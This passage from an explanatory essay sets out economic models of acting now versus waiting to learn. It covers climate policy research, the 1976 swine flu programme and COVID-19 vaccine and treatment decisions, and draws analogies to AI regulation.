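*x*₁ = −(average *a* + average *f*) ÷ (2 × average *e*)

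Webster states the general result as a condition on the cross-derivative of C₂:

if ∂²C₂ / ∂*x*₁∂*x*₂ = 0, then the best *x*₁ is the same with and without learning.

If today's choice does not change the cost of doing a little more or less later, the prospect of learning gives no reason to change today's choice. This is true even if today's emissions do lasting harm. The terms *e x*₁² and *f x*₁ represent later harm caused by what the government does now. The government should count all of that harm at its average value, whether or not a study is coming.

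An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition. A regulator decides how many thousand AI agents to license this year and next. Licensing *x* thousand in a year brings a benefit of 8*x* − *x*². Suppose first that each thousand does either 0 or 8 units of harm, with equal odds, regardless of how many others are licensed. The regulator should license 2 thousand this year, whether or not it will learn the true harm before next year. Next year, it should license 2 thousand again if it has learned nothing, 4 thousand if it has learned that the harm is 0, and none if it has learned that the harm is 8.

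Now suppose that the agents make each other more dangerous, for example because they can fail together, so that harm grows with the square of their total number. Let the harm be ½θ(*x*₁ + *x*₂)², where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Each agent licensed this year raises the harm done by one more agent next year, so the cross-derivative is no longer zero. Without learning, the regulator should again license 2 thousand in each year. If it will learn θ before next year, it should license 2.4 thousand now, then 4 thousand if the agents prove harmless and 0.8 thousand if they do not. Expecting to learn justifies *more* of the risky activity today, because the regulator can make up for a mistake by cutting next year's licences.

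If a regulator cannot withdraw AI agents it has already licensed, and the harm might be severe enough that it would want to, the prospect of learning more can favour issuing fewer licences now.

Webster's example of an interaction uses C₂ = *c x*₂² + *d x*₁*x*₂, which makes the best later choice depend on the earlier one. The resulting formula for *x*₁ gives the level with the highest total cost, because costs in this simplified example fall without limit as *x*₁ grows. This slip does not affect the general condition.

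Webster calls the two choices substitutes when more activity now raises the cost of activity later, as with the interacting agents, and complements when it lowers that cost. For example, a government that trains inspectors of AI companies this year can inspect them more cheaply next year.

In this model, learning matters only if there is an interaction, but even then it may not matter, because two opposing kinds of regret can cancel out. If the damage proves mild, the government will regret having spent so much on prevention, which Webster calls the "sunk cost" case. If the damage proves severe, it will regret having done too little, the "precautionary" case. When severe damage is unlikely but possible, Webster expects the precautionary regret to outweigh the other, so the prospect of learning is a reason for more prevention now. When people expect severe damage but there is a small chance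 that it will be mild, the prospect of learning is a reason for less prevention now.

The condition applies only if the same options will be open later whatever the government does now. In Epstein's farmland example, the amount paved now affects next period's benefits only through what the planner then chooses, so the cross-derivative is zero. The prospect of learning still matters, because land that is paved now cannot be farmland later. Applying the test to AI therefore requires asking both whether a step changes the cost of later steps and whether it rules any of them out.

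Webster concludes that people who argue over whether to act now or wait to learn mostly disagree about how severe the damage will be and how much prevention will cost. Those who want to wait tend to expect mild damage and expensive prevention, and those who want to act expect the reverse. Each side would hold much the same position even if nobody were going to learn more. The same may well be true of AI, where someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely has a reason to oppose costly rules whether or not better evidence is coming.

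### Passive, active and purchased learning

The models so far mostly treat learning as something that happens by itself. Charles Kolstad called this autonomous or *passive* learning and distinguished it from two other kinds, using terms that *Sequential Climate Change Policy* (Parson and Karwat, 2011) adopts. *Purchased* learning comes from paying for research, and *active* learning comes from other things people do, such as introducing a policy and seeing how it works.

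If learning is passive, the information will arrive whether or not a government has started to mitigate the risk, so the government does not have to wait in order to learn. Expecting to know more next year is a reason to wait only if starting now would be hard to undo and the government can tolerate the danger in the meantime.

The price of a study has to be subtracted from the value of what it teaches. In the late-action example, at a probability of 0.3, the government should pay no more than 1.5 units even for a perfect study. But extra funding can sometimes produce an answer sooner. If the answer came in time for mitigation to work fully, the study would be worth 9.0 units, so the government could pay up to 7.5 units more for the faster version.

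With active learning, a government that waits may never learn the level of risk. Suppose it will find out only if it starts to mitigate, perhaps because the mitigation includes inspections of AI companies. Waiting to learn the truth before acting is then no longer an option. If the government can recover half the cost by cancelling, starting at once has an expected loss of 28.5, against 30.7 for doing nothing. If it can recover nothing, it cannot use what it learns from the inspections in this decision, because it has already spent the money.

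Parson and Karwat note that an action that produces useful information deserves extra credit equal to the expected value of that information. This argument does not always favour caution. Inspecting AI companies produces evidence about risk, but so does releasing a powerful model to the public, and a developer can cite what it will learn as a reason for release. The credit has to be weighed against the harm that learning this way might do, and it is small if a safer test would provide the same information.

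### What two periods leave out

Edward Parson and Darshan Karwat explain that climate policy needs a series of decisions because the climate responds both slowly and unpredictably, so a government has to start before it knows enough and then correct its course. If the response were slow but predictable, the government could write the whole plan today, and if it were unpredictable but immediate, the government could deal with each problem as it appeared. The same reasoning applies to AI wherever a safeguard takes time to build. If a study takes one year and the safeguard takes another two, waiting for the study means three years without protection.

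Models with only two decision points are highly simplified, but Parson and Karwat consider the number of decisions "probably the least serious" of the simplifications. Adding more decision points changes little if everything else stays the same. They worry more about the assumptions that learning will arrive on schedule and that today's choice affects later ones only by changing their costs and benefits.

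Learning may come late or not at all, and the two-state example shows how harmful that can be. If the government waits, the study proves inconclusive, and mitigation can by then remove only a quarter of the risk, mitigating without knowing the level of risk is worthwhile only if the probability of high risk exceeds 0.8. A government that puts this probability at 0.6 should have acted at the start, but once it has waited and learned nothing, it should do nothing. At a probability of 0.42, waiting is slightly better than acting at once if the study is certain to give an answer, but worse if the study has more than a 39 per cent chance of failing.

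Research can lead people further from the truth for years. Parson and Karwat call this "negative learning" and cite past projections of ozone loss and West Antarctic Ice Sheet stability as examples. Natural variation or a faulty model can make a wrong conclusion look well supported. They suggest that plans which depend on new observations should specify which observations count, how often to act on them and what corroboration to require.

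Today's choice also shapes what later governments are able and willing to do. Parson and Karwat cite later work by Webster on obstacles to changing a policy once it is in place. If a government expects a rule to be hard to strengthen later, it has a reason to start with a stronger one. The same reasoning supports a weaker rule if it will be hard to loosen. A brief political opportunity is a reason to do more now than if the chance were likely to return. Governments can also influence their successors deliberately, by setting a review date, founding an agency, or creating permits whose owners will defend the policy to protect the permits' value.

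Finally, the models usually have one decision maker, but decisions about climate and AI involve many. Parson and Karwat describe studies in which the prospect of learning made it harder for countries to cooperate, so information left them worse off as a group. This cannot happen to the single rational decision maker in Good's theorem. A government may also put off a burden because it expects a responsible successor to take it on, which leaves the successor with what Parson and Karwat call the "last clear chance" to avoid serious harm.

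## What did climate policy find about acting before the science was settled?

In the early 1990s, economists began to put climate data into models like these. Governments were debating whether to limit greenhouse gas emissions, and according to Webster, the most common argument was that people who expect to learn more should do less for now. The economist David Friedman takes this view in *William Nordhaus*. He argues that uncertainty is a reason to delay because it shrinks as information comes in, and that the greater the uncertainty, the stronger the reason.

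In *Sequential decision-making* (2007), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, describes climate policy as a decades-long process of "act then learn, then act again".

### Hedging until the answer arrives

Alan Manne and Richard Richels brought this approach into climate modelling in 1992 with GLOBAL 2100, a model of energy use and the economy. *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty*, a later study in the same tradition, distinguishes three kinds of planner. The first learns the truth before choosing. The second makes a plan and never revises it. The third has to follow one path until a set date, then learns more and can change course. Comparing the first two gives the value of perfect information, and comparing the last two gives the value of learning later.

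*Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (Ha-Duong, 1998) describes a study by Manne and Richels in which a planner does not know how strict a limit on emissions will prove necessary. There is a 16 per cent chance of a strict limit, a 24 per cent chance of a looser one and a 60 per cent chance of none. According to Parson and Karwat, studies of this kind found that the planner should hedge. If one answer would call for deep early cuts and another for none, the best start is a moderate cut, which the planner then adjusts as evidence comes in.

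Ha-Duong objected to the method. A planner who faces some chance of a strict limit should cut more than one who expects no limit, but part of that difference comes from the stricter average limit rather than from hedging. A fairer comparison would be with a planner who knew from the start that the limit would equal the average of the three. Parson and Karwat warn of the same confusion in studies that add a small chance of extreme damage. This raises the expected damage, which would justify stronger cuts even if nobody cared about uncertainty as such.

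Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger (1992), in *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change*, compared two policies that governments could follow from 1992 to 2002. One made moderate emissions cuts by saving energy, and the other made aggressive cuts by also switching fuels. After 2002, governments would follow the cheapest path that kept warming below a chosen limit. The better initial policy depended on that limit and on climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.

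| Climate sensitivity | Moderate start is cheaper if the limit on warming is above |
|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 2.9°C |
| 2.5°C | 2.1°C |
| 1.5°C | 1.5°C |
| 0.5°C | 0.9°C |

The same researchers found a comparatively small cost difference between the two starts in *The impact of potential abrupt climate changes on near-term policy choices* (Lempert, Schlesinger and Hammitt, 1994), so choosing the wrong one was not very expensive. Abrupt changes, such as a shift in ocean circulation, made climate policy more expensive in the long run but hardly altered that difference. Cheaper ways of cutting emissions would save a great deal after either start. In *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare* (1993), Lempert and Hammitt proposed delaying the costly measures while working to make them cheaper. They put research on emission-reducing technology, reform of institutions and technical aid to developing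 countries ahead of emission targets.

### The price of knowing sooner

In *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, Nordhaus and Popp (1996) used PRICE, a version of Nordhaus's climate-economy model in which the main quantities are uncertain. They estimated that the world would gain $1.5 billion to $2 billion for each year sooner that this uncertainty was resolved. (The version published a year later gave a range of $1 billion to $2 billion.) Three quarters of that value came from learning how much damage warming would do and how much it would cost to cut emissions.

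Learning climate sensitivity alone was worth much less. Hwang, Tol and Hofkes report in *Active Learning and Optimal Climate Policy* that Nordhaus and Popp valued learning it at once, rather than in 50 years, at between $6.9 billion and $11.7 billion. Spread evenly over the 50 years, that is roughly a tenth of the yearly value of resolving all the uncertainty. But these figures assume that damage rises smoothly with temperature. Small errors matter far more when they can push the climate past a threshold. Hwang and colleagues also cite Klaus Keller and others, who put the value of information about climate sensitivity at about $10 billion without a climate threshold and $800 billion with a temperature limit of 2.5°C.

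Ha-Duong weighed the irreversible harm from emissions against the irreversible cost of cutting them. In Ha-Duong's model, governments choose between cutting emissions hard for about two decades and staying close to business as usual. In 2020 they learn whether climate damage is high or low, and then cap carbon dioxide at either 450 or 550 parts per million. There is a 10 per cent chance of high damage, which is 7.8 times as bad as low damage.

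Early cuts make the lower ceiling cheaper to reach, so a government that has made them gains more from learning that damage is high. In the central case, learning in 2020 is worth 2.89 per cent of one year's world output after early cuts and 2.64 per cent after delay. The difference of 0.25 per cent, about $50 billion, roughly halves the extra cost of early cuts, but delay is still cheaper. Early cuts cost 0.51 per cent of output more than delay if governments will learn nothing, and 0.26 per cent more if they will learn.

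Ha-Duong compared early emissions cuts with delay under ten sets of assumptions. The prospect of learning strengthened the case for early cuts in six of them, and Ha-Duong concluded that environmental irreversibility usually dominates. But in those six, delay was cheaper before learning was taken into account. In the other four, early cuts were cheaper and the prospect of learning strengthened the case for delay. Learning narrowed the gap between the two options in every case, by 3 to 70 per cent, because a government that can change course loses less by starting with the wrong option. It never changed which option was better, though Ha-Duong attributes this to allowing only two options.

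Other assumptions did change the answer. Delay was cheaper when the model discounted future costs at 4 per cent, while early cuts were cheaper at 3 per cent. Raising the chance of high damage from 10 to 50 per cent also made early cuts the better choice.

### Why the prospect of learning changed so little

Several economists tested whether a planner who expects to learn should act differently at first from one who does not. Charles Kolstad in 1996, and Alistair and David Ulph in 1997, found almost no difference in models fitted to climate data. According to Webster, expecting to learn led to slightly more early abatement in Nordhaus's results and slightly less in the Ulphs'.

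These economists offered two explanations. First, emissions are irreversible, but this rarely matters to the government. It would matter if bad news made the government want to take carbon back out of the air, but damage in these models was never that severe, and the government could respond well enough by emitting less from then on. Second, carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so a single decade of emissions adds only a little to what is already there.

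Webster got a starker result from a much more detailed model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Industrialised countries, acting as one, choose how fast their emissions may grow from 2010 to 2019, then choose again for the rest of the century. In 2020 they may learn the climate sensitivity, how quickly the oceans take up heat and carbon, and how much damage a given warming does. What they learn greatly affects the second choice, with an 80 per cent chance that they will allow more emissions than they would have without learning and a 14 per cent chance that they will allow less. Yet the best policy for the first decade is no controls at all, with or without learning.

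Webster tried to overturn this result by using discount rates from zero to 10 per cent and a first period of forty years instead of ten. Expecting to learn made a difference only under assumptions that experts did not support. For example, it justified stricter early limits when the chances of high climate sensitivity and slow ocean uptake were both 85 per cent and the chance of high damage was between 95 and 97.5 per cent.

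The reason is that, as Webster had proved, learning matters only if today's choice changes the cost of doing a little more or less later, and the MIT model contained few such links. Real economies probably contain more. For instance, if firms that have to cut emissions now invent cheaper ways of doing so, early cuts lower the cost of later ones. Webster built a simple example with a link of this kind and found a larger effect. So the surprising result partly reflects the climate, where stocks change slowly, and partly reflects what the modellers left out.

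### Cutting emissions in order to learn, or paying to learn

In all these models, information arrives by itself. *Optimal learning on climate change* (van Wijnbergen and Willems, 2015) considers the case where a government's own emissions affect what it learns. It argues that even sceptics, defined as people unsure whether warming is natural or man-made, should want to cut emissions.

In their model the temperature change in each period is

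Δτ = α + βc + ε

where *c* is emissions and ε is random variation in the weather, which lies between −*e* and +*e*. Either warming is natural, so that β is zero and α is positive, or it is man-made, so that α is zero and β is positive. At one level of emissions, *c* = α ÷ β, the two theories predict the same warming and no amount of data from that level can separate them. Van Wijnbergen and Willems assume that sceptics believe the world is at that level. The chance of discovering the truth in one period of about 15 years is

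P = |α − βc| ÷ 2*e*

up to a maximum of 1. With the values they use for one of their illustrations (α = 2, β = 7, *e* = 0.6), cutting emissions by 30 per cent gives an even chance of learning the cause, and cutting them by 60 per cent makes it certain.

Raising emissions would be as informative as cutting them by the same amount. But a government could not take back the extra emissions if they proved harmful, whereas it could burn the fuel later if it had cut emissions needlessly. The argument for learning can be so strong that someone who is unsure whether warming is man-made should emit less than someone who is sure it is, because the person who is sure has nothing to find out.

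Van Wijnbergen and Willems give acid rain as a precedent. When Norwegian lakes turned acidic in the 1960s, people disputed the cause, but governments cut sulphur emissions anyway. After several years the water became less acidic, which persuaded even sceptics.

The same experiment would work poorly with carbon dioxide. Ha-Duong calculated that even the most extreme cuts proposed by 1998 would lower its concentration in 2020 by only 12 parts per million, out of about 400. Scientists also didn't need a cut to identify the cause. Van Wijnbergen and Willems point out that the post-war record contains no break in the trend, yet Parson and Karwat wrote in 2011 that research had established the human cause of climate change "essentially beyond doubt". Van Wijnbergen and Willems's model also leaves out money that governments spend on cutting emissions and cannot recover, and they acknowledge that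 including it would weaken the case.

Hwang and colleagues modeled a planner who can learn about the climate without emitting more. The planner sets a carbon tax and decides how much to spend on weather stations, ships and buoys. This spending makes temperature measurements more accurate, which reveals climate sensitivity sooner. They calculated the best carbon tax for 2015, in dollars per tonne of carbon, under the standard assumption about damage and under one by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which damage climbs steeply at high temperatures.

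| What the planner knows or will learn | Standard damage | Steep damage |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the climate sensitivity | 32.0 | 37.7 |
| Is uncertain and will never learn | 39.0 | 201.2 |
| Learns from existing measurements | 37.6 | 56.4 |
| Also pays for better measurements | 35.8 | 43.2 |

A planner who is learning how sensitive the climate is can set a lower emissions tax now and raise it if the evidence turns out badly. Without that learning, the planner has to insure indefinitely against the small chance that the climate is extremely sensitive. If damage rises steeply with warming, most of the reduction in the tax comes from measurements the world already makes, and paying for better ones lowers it further, but by less.

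Their other headline figure is less reliable. They found that the planner should spend about $340 billion on measurement in the first year, compared with the roughly $450 million the world spent in 2005. But they assumed the planner would stop once measurement error fell below a chosen level, which capped first-year spending at about $341 billion. When they made the required precision ten times stricter, the figure rose to $3.4 trillion. The extra spending speeds up learning only modestly, cutting the time needed to halve the relative uncertainty about climate sensitivity from 51 years to 45. They also fixed the true sensitivity at 3°C in their main simulations, which they admit exaggerates the effect of learning.

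The two studies recommend opposite changes to today's emissions because they assume the information comes from different sources. If only a cut in emissions can reveal the cause of warming, that information should count as a benefit of the cut. But a government that can get the information from instruments can buy them and set its emissions policy separately.

### Did the research deliver?

Ha-Duong and Webster both chose 2020 as the year in which their planners would learn the truth. The history of climate sensitivity shows how optimistic that was. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated it at about 3°C, with a range from 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was still 3°C, and its likely range was 2.5 to 4°C. Forty-two years of satellites, supercomputers and rising temperatures had halved the width of the range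 and left the middle where it was. (The comparison is rough, since Charney's panel did not define its range as the IPCC does.)

Progress was uneven as well as slow. The IPCC raised the bottom of its likely range to 2°C in 2007, then lowered it back to 1.5°C in 2013, which made the range as wide as Charney's. Nearly all the lasting improvement came in the eight years after that. A government that decided in 1979 to wait until the range narrowed would have waited about four decades.

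Scientists did learn things that would have been useful in 1992. Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to keep warming well below 2°C. Under the thresholds that Hammitt and colleagues calculated, an aggressive start is the better choice for a 2°C limit at any sensitivity in the IPCC's 2021 range. Observations may settle more in the coming decades, as the signal of warming grows. *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty* estimates that temperature records up to 2039 could remove more than 60 per cent of the uncertainty about warming in the 2090s, though removing 80 per cent would take until 2089. These estimates use climate models as stand-ins for future observations, so they depend on the real climate behaving like one of the models.

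Some scientists dispute the 2021 range. James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 that the IPCC had underestimated how much air pollution was masking warming, and put climate sensitivity at about 4.5°C. The same year, Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported in *Science* that climate models with low sensitivity fit poorly with satellite measurements of the energy the planet is gaining. Hansen's estimate is at the top of Charney's range and above the IPCC's "likely" range, but within its wider "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C.

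New research can move estimates further from the truth, which Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster called "negative learning" in a 2008 paper of that name. One of their examples is the ozone layer. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences projected that the chemicals then used in spray cans and refrigerators would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the world's ozone. As chemists refined their models, the projected loss fell to only 2 to 4 per cent by 1984. A year later British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of icy cloud particles, and refining the other reactions would not have revealed the omission.

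The two-state example shows how a careful reader of evidence can go wrong in this way. Suppose that AI risk is high, but the government starts by giving that a probability of only 0.3. It commissions two studies, which it believes are independent and right 80 per cent of the time. Unknown to anyone, both use a method that cannot detect the danger, so both report low risk. The government applies Bayes's rule correctly and lowers its probability to 0.10 after the first study and 0.03 after the second, which leaves it much more confident and much further from the truth. Good's theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that people know how reliable their evidence is.

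Friedman's argument for delay assumes that uncertainty falls with time, but as the IPCC noted in 2007, new knowledge can also increase it.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

AI policy shares the basic structure of the climate problem, so Nordhaus and Popp's result may apply to it too. They found that most of the value of climate research lay in learning how much damage to expect and what prevention would cost. For AI, the equivalent questions are how much harm a dangerous ability would do in practice and how well safeguards work for their price. A funder who pays only for tests of what AI systems can do may be funding the equivalent of research on climate sensitivity, which was less valuable.

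The finding that learning hardly affects today's policy is much less likely to carry over to AI. It depends on damage building up gradually, so that a decade of mistakes adds only a small part of the total and a government can make up for them later. A government that got bad news after the release of a dangerous open-weight model would want to take the model back, a situation that never arose in Kolstad's and the Ulphs' climate models. Keller's figures suggest that information is also worth more when there is a threshold to avoid, provided it arrives before anyone crosses it.

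The speed of AI development makes that condition harder to meet. Climate scientists could spend forty years estimating climate sensitivity because its value stayed the same, and each year's temperature readings added to the last. AI researchers measure systems that developers replace within months, but they have the large advantage that they can experiment. There is only one Earth, and the effect of a change in emissions takes about 15 years to see, whereas a laboratory can run the same test on thousands of copies of a model in a day. AI researchers may therefore answer narrow questions about a particular system quickly, while the size of the overall risk stays as uncertain as climate sensitivity did.

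Rivalry also matters more in AI. A country that cuts its emissions lowers the world total by roughly that amount whatever the others do, but a developer that holds back a model while it studies the risk may achieve nothing if a competitor releases a similar one in the meantime. Van Wijnbergen and Willems mention two opposing effects among countries. Each would like the others to pay for an experiment whose results everyone can use, but one country's experiment may also encourage others to try their own. Both effects apply to a developer that pauses, and its rivals can also use the time to take its customers.

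## What do epidemics show about acting on incomplete evidence?

The effects of an early cut in emissions take decades to appear, but health officials who act against an epidemic usually learn within a year or two whether the measure was needed. Researchers can then compare what the officials knew when they decided with what happened afterwards.

### Making a vaccine and giving it

Early in 1976 some recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with an influenza virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insider account of what followed. David Sencer was director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, and lost his job over the affair. Tests showed that the virus had spread among more than 200 recruits, but health workers found no cases in the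 surrounding towns. One recruit died, and most of the other cases were mild.

Americans under 50 had no antibodies to this virus. Many experts also thought a pandemic was due, because they believed one came every 10 or 11 years. Dowdle (2006) rejects this pattern in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, because the gaps between recognised pandemics from 1890 to 1968 were 28, 39 and 11 years.

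Officials had little time because manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the next winter's supply. Once they slaughtered the roosters, as they did every year, they could not start again for several months. In March Sencer recommended buying enough vaccine for the whole population and paying the states to administer it, arguing that unnecessary spending was easier to tolerate than unnecessary deaths. President Gerald Ford agreed, and Congress provided $137 million.

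By early April nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere else. That spring, according to Dowdle, a panel of 15 scientists put the probability of further outbreaks at 0.10 and thought any epidemic would resemble those of 1957 and 1968 more than that of 1918. Vaccination went ahead anyway and reached 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then noticed an excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials halted the programme on 16 December, and the pandemic never came. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the excess at one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be about 450 cases.

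Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg (1978) argue in *Reflections*, a chapter of their study of the affair, that Sencer had combined two decisions. The government had to order the vaccine within weeks, but it did not have to decide in March whether to inject anyone. It could have stored the vaccine and started vaccinating only if a second outbreak occurred. One member of CDC's advisory committee had wanted a stockpile from the start. By autumn, months without a new case had made a pandemic look much less likely, and the government could have used that evidence if it had not already decided to vaccinate.

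As one expert described it to Neustadt and Fineberg, the advisers' reasoning fitted into a four-cell table: a pandemic or none, and a vaccination programme or none. Public health suffered avoidable harm only if a pandemic arrived and there was no programme. If that were right, vaccination would be the best choice however likely a pandemic was, like the 0.4-unit mitigation in the two-state example. But the table makes the probability of a pandemic seem irrelevant because it leaves out harm from the vaccine itself.

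The two-state example can show the value of deciding separately whether to build a mitigation and whether to use it. In the version with a delay, a government that waited for a study could remove only a quarter of the risk afterwards. Suppose the study is quick and the delay comes entirely from building the mitigation. Suppose also that building it accounts for 5 of its 20 units and using it for the other 15. A government that builds now, and uses the mitigation only if the study finds high risk, loses 70 units if risk is high and 6 if it is low. At a probability of 0.3, its expected loss is 25.2 units, compared with 29.2 for waiting unprepared, previously the best choice. If some of the danger comes before the study ends, preparing is still better than waiting unprepared as long as the mitigation can remove more than about 37 per cent of the risk.

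Sencer and Millar reply that officials feared the disease would spread faster than they could vaccinate. The record gives them some support, since at the 1976 pace officials would have vaccinated about 40 million people in two months, in a country of more than 200 million. Neustadt and Fineberg thought everyone would move faster once the danger was visible, and leading sceptics in the states told them that two months would have been enough, which is plausible but was never tested.

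Similarly, AI developers can often prepare a safeguard before deciding whether to use it. A company can build a system for vetting customers before it knows whether its next model needs one, then switch it on if tests show that the model does. This works only if the safeguard can take effect before the harm spreads.

The 1976 programme also shows how little a small trial can reveal about rare harm. Field trials had found the vaccine safe. But if it caused one extra case of Guillain-Barré per 100,000 people, a trial of 3,000 had only a 3 per cent chance of including even one. Sencer and Millar conclude that such reactions are discovered only when many people receive a vaccine. The same arithmetic applies to an AI model that fails dangerously in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 3,000 conversations would almost certainly miss the fault, but a service handling a million conversations a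 day would produce about ten failures in that time.

### Factories for vaccines that might fail

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several governments paid for vaccine production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies normally wait for approval before building commercial-scale factories, which delays mass vaccination by at least six months. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimates what avoiding that delay was worth. If a vaccine failed its trials, the government lost what it had spent on the factory, but it had not exposed the public to an ineffective vaccine.

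Castillo and colleagues assume that the pandemic cost the world $1 trillion a month, twice the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output. They call this conservative because the figure also has to cover illness, death and lost schooling. On that basis, factories able to make 3 billion vaccine courses a year were worth $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 for each course of yearly capacity. Each extra billion courses of capacity added less value than the one before, because the first doses go to the people who need them most.

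By these estimates, capacity for another billion vaccine courses a year would be worth $989 billion if it opened in April 2021 and $576 billion if it opened in July, so a three-month delay would destroy about 40 per cent of its value. The July figure works out to $576 per course, while governments were paying manufacturers between $6 and $40. Even if building the capacity cost $40 per course, a 7 per cent chance that it would be used would be enough to justify building it.

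The manufacturers had much less reason to take the risk. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Preparing for a Pandemic* that raising capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion vaccine courses was worth $1.75 trillion to society but would bring companies only about $30 billion in revenue. They therefore advise governments to pay most factory costs directly, whether or not the vaccine succeeds. A contract for doses alone encourages a company to build a small factory and fill the order slowly.

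Ahuja and colleagues also compare what governments did with what the team's model recommended in August 2020 and with waiting for approval before building anything.

| Capacity built before approval | US vaccination complete | World vaccination complete | Benefit to the world compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | October 2021 | September 2022 | – |
| Actual | July 2021 | June 2022 | $1.6 trillion |
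| Recommended | March 2021 | October 2021 | $2.7 trillion |

By this estimate, governments' gamble saved the world three months, and a larger one would have saved another eight. Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), a blog post by a member of the team, reports that the advisers recommended spending $100 billion or more and met "sticker shock" everywhere. At $1 trillion a month, the pandemic cost $100 billion every three days.

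The case for building early is strong, but the estimates probably overstate it. The table counts the benefits of vaccines that did succeed, although the model had assumed a low chance of success for each candidate, and Ahuja and colleagues admit that the outcome may have been lucky. Castillo and colleagues also assume that health services use all the capacity until 70 per cent of people are vaccinated. *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that manufacturers had made 11 billion doses by the end of 2021, and that the main limit in developing countries by then was health systems' ability to give them, so more factories would not have removed that limit.

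Buying early is not always worthwhile. At the start of the pandemic, governments and aid agencies rushed to buy masks and other protective equipment, some through advance contracts at very high prices. According to *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic*, so many new firms entered the market that supply soon exceeded demand. Some buyers had overpaid to get their goods only slightly sooner. Spending early on vaccine factories saved much more time because they take far longer to build than masks take to make.

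### Treating patients in order to learn

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors had to care for patients without a proven treatment. The British RECOVERY trial let them treat patients while learning which drugs worked. As *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* describes, the trial ran in 176 hospitals and randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of four treatments: dexamethasone, hydroxychloroquine, azithromycin or a combination of two HIV drugs. Because the assignment was random, any large difference in survival between the groups was probably due to the treatment.

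The trial enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020 and had enrolled 11,303 by 8 June. An independent committee checked the results as they came in, and the organisers could drop a drug or add another without starting a new trial. On 5 June they announced that hydroxychloroquine, which had been widely promoted as a cure, had failed. Eleven days later they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* reports that the dexamethasone comparison included 2,104 patients on the drug and 4,321 on usual care.

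Dexamethasone cut the risk of death within 28 days by 36 per cent among patients on ventilators and by 18 per cent among those receiving only oxygen, according to *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort*. The paper notes as weaknesses that doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug, there was no placebo, and usual care varied. But other, smaller trials also found that steroids helped, though by differing amounts.

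If doctors had waited for evidence before treating anyone, they would have learned nothing about which drugs worked, because the evidence came from treating patients. Giving every patient the most promising drug would also have taught them little, because they would have had no comparison group. The trial did leave thousands of patients on usual care, and some of them might have lived if they had been given dexamethasone, though no doctor could have known that in March.

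AI developers could use the same method for harms that happen often. A company could randomly assign users to two versions of a safeguard and count how many in each group got help committing fraud. RECOVERY produced a result in three months partly because so many of its patients died. An AI catastrophe has never happened, and no developer could ethically leave a comparison group exposed to one, so a trial cannot directly measure how well a safeguard prevents it.

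Officials can also learn about a measure's effects without a randomised trial, by watching how an outbreak responds. Shea, Tildesley and colleagues (2014) calculated what such learning could have been worth in Britain's 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, a viral disease of livestock, in *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information*. Farmers and officials slaughtered about 7 million animals, and the epidemic cost around £8 billion. Scientists disagreed about how widely to cull, partly because they were unsure how far the disease travelled between farms.

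Shea and colleagues tested four strategies in three versions of one model. All four strategies include culling on infected farms. The table shows the value of the livestock lost in each case, in millions of pounds.

| Farms culled | Short-range spread | Spread as in 2001 | Long-range spread | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected farms only | 85 | 5,129 | 284 | 1,833 |
| Also farms with dangerous contacts | 55 | 1,901 | 221 | 726 |
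| Also neighbouring farms | 82 | 1,162 | 378 | 541 |
| Dangerous contacts and all farms within 3 km | 260 | 2,538 | 382 | 1,060 |

(The paper prints 221 for neighbouring farms under long-range spread, but its averages require 378.)

If the three patterns are equally likely, officials who must pick one strategy should cull neighbouring farms too. This strategy is best under only one pattern, but mistakes are most expensive under that pattern. Knowing the true pattern in advance would lower the expected loss by £61 million, or 11 per cent.

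Officials would not know it in advance, but suppose they learn it after a month and can then change strategy. They should start with the milder cull of infected farms and dangerous contacts, and being able to change strategy saves £20 million, a third of what perfect information would have saved. But if they initially give the 2001 pattern a probability of one half, they should cull neighbouring farms from the first day. Learning after a month then saves only £0.8 million of a possible £46 million, because most of the damage from a wrong start has already happened. In 2001 officials did begin with dangerous contacts and extend the cull to neighbouring farms within about a month, though nobody had planned this as a way to learn.

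The same study examined measles vaccination, based on a 2010 outbreak in Malawi. Health workers did not know whether the children at risk were mostly under 5 or much older. It found that they should start with the smallest and fastest campaign, for children under 5, if they could change the target age within 90 days, but should include children up to 10 from the start if they could change it only much later.

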